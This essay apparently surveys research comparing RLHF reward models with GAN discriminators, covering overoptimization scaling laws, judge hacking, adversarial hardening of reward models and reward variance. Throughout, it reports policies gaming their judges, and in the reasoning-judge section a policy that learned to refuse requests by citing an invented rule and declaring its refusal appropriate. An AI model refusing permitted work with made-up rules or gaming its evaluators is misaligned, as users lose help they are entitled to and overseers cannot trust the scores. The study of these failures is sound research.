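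In an ideal GAN, the discriminator responds to each generator, so any systematic difference between the generator's output and the real data lowers the generator's score. Goodfellow writes the simplest version with the generator's minimization in the outer loop and the discriminator's maximization in the inner one. In RLHF with a frozen judge, the policy responds last instead, and nothing corrects the judge afterward.

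Moving first can be an advantage. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which one of the leader's two actions is better whatever the follower does. When both players move at once, the leader takes that action and earns 2. If the leader instead commits in advance to choosing between the two actions with equal probability, the follower is indifferent between its own actions. The standard definition assumes that the follower breaks this tie in the leader's favor, in which case the leader earns 3.5.

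In a Stackelberg game, the leader gains by anticipating the follower's response. Standard reward model training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on existing comparisons without accounting for how a policy will respond to the resulting scores. RLHF therefore has the order of moves of a Stackelberg game but lacks the foresight that makes leading valuable. A designer could add some foresight by setting the KL weight high enough to limit how far the policy can exploit the reward model's likely errors.

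Once developers start retraining the judge, the policy can be the leader instead. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes STA-RLHF, a 2024 method in which the language model is the leader and the reward model is the follower. Gauthier and colleagues assign the same roles in iterative RLHF because the reward model trains on whatever the policy produces.

*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) presents one algorithm for each choice of leader. When the policy leads, the algorithm trains the reward almost to convergence on the current policy's data between small policy updates, as in methods such as Ho and Ermon's. When the reward leads, the algorithm updates it cautiously, using data from the whole training history. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar rule, in which the follower updates quickly and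 the leader slowly.

The best reply from people who favor the comparison is that the two judges differ in how fast they learn. A frozen reward model is a leader with a learning speed of zero, and a discriminator trained almost to its optimum after each generator update is a fast follower. Developers can choose speeds in between, so findings about the relative speed of two learners may apply to RLHF once the reward model is also updated during training.

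Retraining still doesn't guarantee the result that an ideal GAN would reach. Gauthier and colleagues show that the full gradient for a leading policy combines the usual policy gradient, which treats the judge as fixed, with a second part that accounts for how the policy's current responses will change the judge at its next retraining. With accurate labels, a policy trained on both parts would tend to avoid overrated responses, because labels on those responses would lower its later rewards.

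Standard iterative RLHF leaves out the second part. The policy then exploits the judge's errors, and retraining the judge on the resulting responses can reinforce those errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse. Their proofs assume a reward model with a single best fit to any set of data, which large neural networks may not have. In their tests on small networks, collapse was especially likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true measure of quality. A judge can therefore keep receiving new data, as a discriminator does, and still fail to correct the policy.

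Refitting removes some of the differences between RLHF and a GAN but leaves others in place:

| | GAN | RLHF with a frozen judge | RLHF with a judge refitted on new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score estimates | Real data relative to generated samples | Preference | Preference |
| Ideal score at the end | Equal for all samples | Still ranks responses | Still ranks responses |
| Labels | Free | A closed set | New judgments for each refit |
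| Best possible outputs | Match the data | Can surpass demonstrations | Can surpass demonstrations |
| Starting point | Usually random weights | A capable language model | A capable language model |
| Networks that learn during the run | Two | One | Two |
| Which one responds | The discriminator, in the ideal case | The policy | Depends on relative speed |

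## The view that a stronger judge can stay frozen

A frozen judge only has to stay reliable until the policy stops training. Developers can therefore accept that every learned judge has errors and still hope to avoid refitting theirs, as long as those errors do little harm over the planned amount of optimization. To strengthen the judge, they can make it larger, train it on more comparisons, let it reason before scoring, or train it in advance on responses likely to fool it.

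On this view, it doesn't matter if the gold score would eventually fall, as long as training stops before then. The case for freezing the judge depends on where the gold score peaks and how much a better judge delays the peak.

### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the peak for two ways of optimizing against a reward model: reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score, while the policy's weights stay the same. For both methods, they plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-n, this divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

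With the initial policy's average score set to zero, two formulas fit the gold scores well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, β controls how strongly overoptimization lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. They note that the reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

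The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues show their fitted coefficients only in graphs, so the values of β in this example are illustrative. Every row uses α = 1.

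| Method | β | KL divergence at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

Reducing β by a fifth raises the best-of-n peak by a quarter, but reaching that peak takes about 1,400 responses per prompt instead of 147. Under reinforcement learning, the same reduction lets the policy reach 2.7 times the KL divergence before the gold score starts to fall. The score is back at its starting value once the divergence reaches 7.4 times its value at the peak. Both formulas have a peak whenever β is above zero, so the formulas imply that a stronger judge can delay the decline but can't prevent it.

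Reinforcement learning and best-of-n need separate limits on KL divergence, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it for a similar improvement.

Results on a single question can be much more erratic than these average curves. One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. A reward model with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge" when given ten responses, but a description of a tornado when given a hundred. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

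Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error behind the curves. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise by a fixed share of every gain in the proxy score, or 75% if the noise variance were one third that of the gold score. Such noise slows the gold score's rise but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal, and therefore most of β, to the reward model's failures on responses unlike its training data.

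The same pattern appears when developers train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to such methods, measuring quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula fits well, but a simple quadratic in d fits about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for this exact curve.

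### Judge size, data and policy size

Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of judge size by training reward models of different sizes on 90,000 comparisons and using each to train the same 1.2-billion-parameter policy. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the judge's size, but β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the judge's parameter count. Each equal reduction in β therefore required multiplying the judge's size by about the same factor.

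The effect of more data was less regular, and Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for it. They suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whether that loss came from a larger model or more data, but found only weak evidence for this.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes a formula for data. Its gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and its proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion and train on up to 300,000 comparisons. The theory treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The policy's average gain in gold reward is then at most

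σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

While K is the smaller term, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. Once the logarithm is the smaller term, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. If pM is 100,000, the logarithm is 12.2. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise it to only 16.8 and increase the largest possible gain by 17%. The predicted curve, which follows the square root of a logarithm, fit the experimental results with an R² of 97% to 99%.

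In this theory, a larger judge can't get past the limit, because the proof covers every possible way of using the comparisons. But the theory assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third. A large pretrained judge can generalize from one response to another, which is probably part of why size helps in practice.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger policy did not exploit the reward model any sooner, though intuition from GANs might suggest that the judge has to keep pace with the policy's size. They trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a reward model with only 12 million. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A reward model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

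That result supports keeping the judge frozen, but it comes from two policy sizes tested in 2022. Gao and colleagues didn't think their policies could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and they warn that the scaling laws may not hold for models that can.

### Newer judges and stronger policies

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether the harm depends on the judge's own quality or on its advantage over the policy. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, using frozen language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters as judges. Each judge read a solution without the reference answer and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether it was correct.

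Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions, then tracked how many wrong solutions it accepted as training went on. The "fooled fraction" is the increase in that share divided by the largest increase possible. It is 0 if the judge does no worse than at the start and 1 if it accepts every wrong solution. These are the results for the smaller policy, which began with an accuracy of 33%:

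| Frozen judge | Fooled fraction late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.85 | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge did better, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how long a judge can stay frozen.

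Even the best judge in the table only kept the policy from getting worse. The judge may not be the reason, because rewarding this policy directly for correct answers didn't produce a detectable gain either. But the direct reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while none of the judges detectably improved it.

In Wang's experiments, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge had 4.9 times as many as the larger policy. The 3-billion-parameter judge's fooled fraction still reached one half 3.5 times sooner, which suggests that a judge's size relative to its policy does not decide how long it holds out. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size mattered little, but Wang's 12 pairings of judge and policy, with two to four runs each, were too few to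 separate the effect of relative size from that of the judge's own size statistically. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction.

Wang also cites creative-writing experiments by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, in which the size of the reward model mattered most, even when the reward model was already far larger than the policy. A conference rejected their 2025 paper, so it adds only modest support.

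Developers of the most capable models may not have a stronger model to use as a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies this situation with a policy in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash and a weaker frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In ordinary training, the policy quickly learned to exploit the judge, and it did so faster when the judge was even weaker. When a critic debated the policy in front of the same frozen judge, the judge's performance held up throughout training. Adding another round of debate compensated for a weaker judge. These results support keeping the judge's weights fixed, but only if the judge has help evaluating each answer.

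A judge can also use more compute on each verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that wrote out their reasoning with judges that scored immediately. They trained these judges on examples scored by a much larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. They then used the frozen judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They left out a KL penalty, since adding one had not improved results.

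Judges without reasoning led to overoptimization even at 14 billion parameters, while a reasoning judge with only 4 billion produced a policy with very high gold scores. The two kinds of judge had differed much less in their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, so that test poorly predicted how they would perform in training.

The high gold scores were misleading because the policy had learned to refuse requests by citing an invented rule, then state that its refusal was appropriate. This trick worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the usual judge on a separate public benchmark. On that benchmark, a policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

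The gold judge no longer measured quality better than the proxy did. A shared weakness is a plausible explanation, because the successful reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, which Liu and colleagues found to be essential. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude in their survey that more capacity to reason does not necessarily make an evaluator more robust. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute, and Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the judge as to train the policy.

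### Hardening the judge before freezing it

Even a reward model with 340 billion parameters has errors that a search can find. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to search for poor responses that a reward model overrates. They tested three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, and human raters confirmed the error in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled cases respectively. The largest model gave high scores to some responses with no punctuation. The three models differ in more than size, so we can't tell from these figures how much size helps.

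Bukharin and colleagues then used the search to improve reward models before policy training. They paired each overrated response with an ordinary response to the same prompt and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and searched it for errors again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded, so they could freeze the reward model and train the policy.

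This method moves GAN-style adversarial training to before policy training. The search model takes the generator's place, and the reward model learns from its outputs as a discriminator would. As in a GAN, the labels require no human annotation, because the method assumes that the response found by the search is worse. But the search model is only a stand-in for the policy that will be trained later. The reward model learns to avoid the errors that the search model found, and the policy may find different ones after the reward model is frozen.

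Hardening the judge still helped against real policies. With 8-billion-parameter policies and reward models, policies trained against the hardened judge stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. In a separate test with a simulated gold reward, hardening raised the best gold score only slightly. It mainly prevented the later decline, which is what a developer who wants a frozen judge needs.

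Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, rising from 83.3% to 84.0% on a standard benchmark. The method took 672 GPU hours, about three times the 224 needed for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 of the new examples made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

The method identifies suspect responses partly by checking where two reward models disagree. Among responses found by the search, greater disagreement went with lower gold scores (correlation −0.70), but among ordinary responses there was almost no relationship (−0.05). Disagreement is therefore useful for finding extreme failures but gives little information about ordinary responses. It also misses any response that both reward models overrate.

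Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, hardened reward models without training a search model. They altered existing responses in ways that should not improve them, such as inserting irrelevant sentences. If y′ is the altered version of response y to prompt x, the training loss for most of these changes includes a penalty of

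w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

where w sets its weight. An altered response that scores half a point above the original adds 0.25w to the loss, and one that scores lower adds nothing. Tamber and colleagues combined several kinds of alteration with small disturbances to the model's internal representation of the text.

The training covers a list of known changes, and protection against one kind often failed to carry over to another. Combined training reduced the success rate of simple character and word edits from 93% to 63%, but more natural word substitutions still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%. Tamber and colleagues allowed hundreds of editing steps per attempt, so this was a severe test. They stress that no method gave complete protection.

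They then used the frozen reward models to train language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Policies trained against the hardened judges tended to drift less from the reference model. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, also rated their responses better, which suggests that they had not simply learned less. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, medium-strength hardening and a KL weight of 0.02, it rated the hardened judge's policy better in 46.1% of comparisons and the ordinary judge's in 39.9%, with ties in the rest. At a KL weight of 0.01, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. The advantage was statistically significant but small.

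Stronger hardening gave similar results, even though that reward model had a higher loss on held-out comparisons than the ordinary one. As with the reasoning judges, performance on a fixed set of comparisons did not predict how well the judge would hold up during policy training.

### Testing whether a frozen judge is enough

Neither hardening experiment compares the frozen judge with one refitted during policy training, and PARED made that comparison only with a judge of 44 terms. A convincing test would give both judges the same number of labels and the same amount of compute. Developers would choose a stopping point in advance, then train well past it to see where the policy's quality peaks. If, over several runs, the policy trained with the frozen judge matched the one trained with the refitted judge at that stopping point, and its quality had not begun to fall, refitting would be unnecessary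 for that amount of training.

The test would have to measure quality with human raters or tasks that have checkable answers. Liu and colleagues' results show that a stronger language model isn't a safe substitute, because the policy can learn to fool both models in the same way. The test should also include an opponent trained to search for errors in the finished judge, because one training run may miss errors that a later or more capable policy would find.

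A frozen judge can be good enough for one amount of optimization but not for more. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, suppose a developer freezes the judge with β = 0.5 and stops training at a KL divergence of 10. The policy is past its peak, but its gold score is still 99% of the maximum. If training continues to a divergence of 40, the score falls to 36% of the maximum. At that same divergence, a policy trained against the judge with β = 0.4 still scores 93% of its own maximum, which is higher.

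## Whether a judge can be too good for the model it trains

People usually worry that a frozen reward model is too weak a judge, but GAN researchers often worried that the discriminator was too strong. They found that a generator could stop improving when its discriminator became too accurate, and many concluded that they had to keep the two networks evenly matched. If reward models work the same way, strengthening the judge could eventually slow the policy's learning.

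### How an accurate discriminator stalls the generator

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained a DCGAN, a standard image-generating GAN of the time, for 1, 10 or 25 epochs. They then froze the generator and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. This discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates. As it continued to train, the gradient available to the generator shrank by a factor of as much as 100,000 within 4,000 updates.

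Their explanation is geometric. An image has thousands of pixels, but a generator usually computes them from far fewer random numbers, so its images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Real images seem to lie on a thin surface too. Two such surfaces barely overlap, much as two curves drawn on paper usually cross only at isolated points, so some discriminator can separate real from generated images perfectly. That discriminator outputs 0 for almost every generated image and for slightly altered versions of it, so its gradient there is zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, log 2, however close together the surfaces are, so a generator whose images are almost right gets no more guidance than one that produces noise.

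Arjovsky and Bottou also prove a limit on the gradient. If the discriminator's output and slope together differ from those of the perfect discriminator by less than ε, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

M ε / (1 − ε)

where M reflects how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. At ε = 0.01 the limit is about 0.01M, and at ε = 0.0001 it is about 0.0001M. With this loss, developers have to choose between an inaccurate discriminator and a vanishing gradient.

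### Changing the loss

Goodfellow had already argued in his tutorial against weakening the discriminator. Only an optimal discriminator correctly estimates the ratio of real to generated probabilities, so he thinks it is fine for the discriminator to overpower the generator. He blames the vanishing gradient on the generator's loss. In the simplest version of the game, the generator minimizes log(1 − D), the saturating loss. Goodfellow recommends minimizing −log D, the non-saturating loss, instead. Both losses fall as D rises, but they differ greatly when D is close to zero.

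Let D = σ(a), where a is the discriminator's logit, its output before conversion to a probability. The slope with respect to a is −σ(a) for the saturating loss and −(1 − σ(a)) for the non-saturating loss. These are their sizes:

| Logit for a generated sample | Saturating loss | Non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

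At a logit of −10, the discriminator is almost certain that the sample is generated. The saturating loss is nearly flat there, while the non-saturating loss has a slope of almost 1 in magnitude with the same discriminator.

But the generator's gradient is this slope multiplied by how much the logit changes when the sample changes slightly. If the logit is flat around the sample, the gradient is still zero. If the logit varies only because of errors in the discriminator, the non-saturating loss passes those errors to the generator at full strength.

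Arjovsky and Bottou repeated their experiment with the non-saturating loss. As the discriminator improved, the gradients generally grew larger and noisier, and updates based on them made the images noticeably worse. The survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) likewise concludes that this loss reduced the problem of vanishing gradients but left training unstable.

Goodfellow recognized that an overconfident discriminator could produce very large gradients. His remedy was one-sided label smoothing, which trains the discriminator to output 0.9 instead of 1 for real samples and keeps its target for generated samples at 0. He also reported that updating the discriminator several times per generator update did not usually bring a clear improvement, although his argument suggests it should. His case against deliberately weakening the discriminator is sound in theory, but a better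 loss does not guarantee that a nearly perfect discriminator will give the generator useful directions.

### Limiting the slope or the information

Arjovsky and Bottou preferred to change what the judge measures. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Suppose all the real data lie at 0 on a line and all the generated samples at 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2, or 0.69, and the Wasserstein distance is 1. If the generator moves its samples to 0.01, the divergence is still 0.69, but the Wasserstein distance falls to 0.01.

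Later in 2017, the Wasserstein GAN applied this idea. Its judge, called a critic, outputs a score that can be any number instead of a probability, and is trained to score real samples as far above generated ones as possible, on average. The score may change by at most one point per unit of distance. In the example, the best critic's score rises steadily from the generated samples to the real data, with a slope of exactly 1 however small the gap. More training brings the critic closer to this constant slope, whereas it brings an ordinary discriminator closer to a sudden step that is flat on both sides. Developers can therefore train the critic close to its optimum before each generator update. However, they can enforce the slope limit only approximately, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

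The variational discriminator bottleneck, which Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced in 2018, limits how much information the judge gets about each sample. One part of the network turns the sample into a noisy code, and the judge classifies it from the code alone. A penalty keeps the average KL divergence between these codes and a fixed reference distribution below a chosen limit. The penalty's weight rises when the divergence is above the limit and falls when it is below.

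For example, suppose the code is a single number with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and the reference is a standard normal distribution. If the code averages m for real images and −m for generated ones, the KL divergence is m²/2, so a limit of 0.5 keeps m at or below 1. At m = 1, the best possible classifier is right 84% of the time, and its average logit for a generated image is −2, where even the saturating loss has a slope of 0.12. The bottleneck keeps the gradient usable by making the judge less accurate, whereas the Wasserstein critic can be as accurate as its slope limit allows.

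Developers have also used information bottlenecks in reward models, but for a different reason. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method that uses one to deal with misspecified rewards.

### What a policy learns from its scores

All these remedies preserve or repair the gradient that passes from the judge through the sample to the generator, but a language model policy gets only a score for each response. Policy gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE, which Goodfellow suggests for GANs that generate text, compare the scores of complete responses and make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

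For a single prompt, and leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient of the average reward is

E[(r(y) − r̄) ∇ log π(y)]

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The size of this gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the root-mean-square size of ∇ log π(y). Halving the spread of the scores therefore halves the largest possible gradient. If every response gets the same score, the gradient is zero.

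A judge can thus be useless to a GAN generator but useful to a policy. A pass-or-fail test is flat almost everywhere, so a generator could learn nothing from its gradient, but a policy can learn from the test whenever some responses pass and others fail. Conversely, a generator could follow the gradient of a judge whose score slopes steeply around every response, but a policy would have no differences in score to learn from if that judge scored all of its responses the same.

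Goodfellow's advice about the loss still matters when a discriminator supplies the reward. Suppose a very confident discriminator assigns logits of −9.5 and −10.5 to two responses. If the reward is D, the two rewards differ by only 0.00005. If the reward is log D, as in the PARED experiments, they differ by 1.0. The discriminator is equally accurate in both cases, and its confidence that both responses are generated does no harm if the reward preserves the difference between them.

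### When every response gets the same score

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common policy gradient method, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. With pass-or-fail rewards, a group teaches the policy nothing if every response passes or every response fails. If each response passes independently with probability p, the chance of this happening in a group of eight is

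(1 − p)⁸ + p⁸

| Pass rate on the prompt | Groups with identical scores |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 92% |

The judge could be perfectly accurate in every row. At a pass rate of 1%, it correctly rejects almost everything, so only about 77 of every 1,000 groups contain a difference in reward that the model can learn from. Easier prompts, partial credit or a better starting policy might help, but a more accurate judge would not.

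An average pass rate can hide this problem. If a policy always passes on half of its prompts and always fails on the other half, its average is 50%, but the samples in each group all get the same result.

GRPO usually also divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Seven scores of 0.50 and one of 0.51 then produce the same update as seven failures and one pass. This helps the model learn from small but real differences, but it magnifies small errors just as much, and it doesn't help when all the scores in a group are identical.

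Developers can also reduce the spread of scores by averaging them across criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) measured this with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 32-billion-parameter judge that graded responses on several criteria. The variance within a group was 0.20 for instruction following and 0.17 for accuracy, but only 0.10 for the weighted average across all criteria. A response that is accurate but incomplete, for example, can get the same average as one that is complete but inaccurate. The same judge produced all the scores, so the loss of spread came from averaging them.

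### Accuracy and reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for reward models. It defines reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a particular policy's responses to a prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on how far apart they are. If three responses have gold rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, a reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 is perfectly accurate, but its variance is 2,500 times smaller than that of the gold rewards.

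Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the policy's average reward to rise by a fixed amount. With v as the average reward variance for the initial policy, this minimum grows in proportion to

v^(−1/3)

A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes the minimum training time ten times longer. The result applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. Razin and colleagues show that low variance makes the gradient small at the start and also limits how fast it can grow. The proof needs this limit because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly during training. They assume exact gradients and very small training steps.

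In a simpler setting, where the policy has a separate parameter for each possible response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the likely ones, while the inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher score and misranks most of the others. They stress that accurate reward models are not inherently bad for training, since at almost any level of accuracy some work well and others badly.

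Multiplying every reward by a constant increases the variance, but it isn't a full solution because it also weakens the KL penalty relative to the rewards by that constant. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so low variance meant that a model separated the policy's own responses poorly.

For the main experiment, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used an existing reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models, varying the share of prompts whose comparisons came from the policy's own responses. They also made a perfectly accurate proxy by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. These are the properties of four of the judges:

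| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold reward raised the policy's gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the gold reward directly. After one epoch, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the correlation for accuracy is negative partly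 because the set was chosen to include a perfect judge with compressed scores.

High variance did not guarantee the best results either. In a second experiment with public reward models, one had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, and those gains did not lead to the best gold scores. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy.

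The advantage of a less accurate proxy can also be temporary. Razin and colleagues found that, in longer runs, the gold score leveled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold score with less KL divergence from the initial policy. So accuracy still affects how far training can safely go, even when variance has more influence on its early speed.

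The vanishing gradient has a counterpart in RLHF. It arises when a judge gives nearly equal scores to the policy's current outputs, and accuracy alone doesn't cause it. This gives developers another possible reason to refit a judge. The table shows much higher variance for the reward model trained on the policy's own responses, and a frozen judge may separate responses less well once the policy has changed. Razin and colleagues measured variance only for the initial policies, so their experiments don't show how quickly this happens.

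### Differences that don't matter

A judge can also produce high variance by scoring equally good responses differently. Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate this with a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won titles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer Djokovic to Farah, and might learn to prefer Sock to Farah.

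The problem remains even if every good response outranks every bad one. In Viswanathan and colleagues' simplest model, one step in quality is worth one point, and irrelevant features move the score by up to half a point in either direction. If half of the policy's responses are good, quality contributes 0.25 to the variance of the score and irrelevant features contribute 0.083, a quarter of the total. If 99% of the responses are good, quality contributes 0.0099, so irrelevant features account for 89%. As the policy improves, a growing share of the remaining signal comes from irrelevant features.

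Viswanathan and colleagues respond by treating similar scores as ties. They estimate how uncertain the scores are by running the reward model several times with different parts randomly switched off. On benchmarks of instruction following and mathematics, training on the resulting rewards was never significantly worse than training on the original ones, and was often much better. The method makes it more common for every response in a group to get the same reward, but the policy should learn nothing from eight equally good responses.

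The spread of rewards is therefore hard to interpret on its own. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of rewards fell from about 1.8 to 0.6 on grade-school math problems as the models settled on correct solutions. On harder problems, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters failed to learn, and the standard deviation stayed high. The paper attributes this high standard deviation to guessing.

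### Too strict or too strong

Calling a judge "too good" can mean that it is too strict or too strong. A judge is strict if it gives high scores to few of the policy's outputs, and strong if it ranks those outputs correctly. For example, if eight solutions deserve marks from 21 to 28 out of 100, a grader who knows these marks exactly but sets the pass mark at 50 will fail all eight. With a pass mark of 25, the same grader will pass four and fail four. The grader is equally strong in both cases, but the policy can learn only when the pass mark is lower.

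Leniency can also slow training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group as Razin's work, proves that giving credit to mediocre responses can delay a policy's progress for an arbitrarily long time. In the paper's simplest setting, training raises a response's logit at a rate equal to its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all the others a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.8. The mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.16 and the best response's at only 0.018, so the policy at first moves mostly toward the mediocre response.

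If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, that response's logit slowly falls and the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.02. A judge that is harsher than the gold standard can therefore speed up learning, as long as the policy sometimes produces the best response.

Shang and colleagues tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction satisfied, and the other gave a point only when the response satisfied both. When one instruction was initially much easier for the model, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the stricter reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

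They also tried to make accuracy a better measure for choosing reward models. Their version ignores a ranking error when the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training would not usually reinforce that response. Across 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted gains in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so developers still lack a dependable way to tell before training which reward model will work well.

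The earlier experiments give little reason to think that a judge's strength is harmful in itself. Larger judges did better in Gao and colleagues' work and, within each model family, in Wang's. Wang's judges all initially accepted the same share of correct solutions, but the stronger ones would have accepted fewer wrong solutions, so the experiment did not fully separate strength from strictness.

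A better test would use one policy, a set of math problems with known answers, and a strong judge that scores each solution. Solutions that score above a chosen cutoff would pass. Moving the cutoff would change the judge's strictness without changing how it ranks the solutions. To weaken the judge instead, researchers could choose some groups at random and, in each, swap the verdicts of one correct solution that passed and one wrong solution that failed. This would make the judge less accurate but leave the number of passes in every group, and therefore the variance, unchanged.

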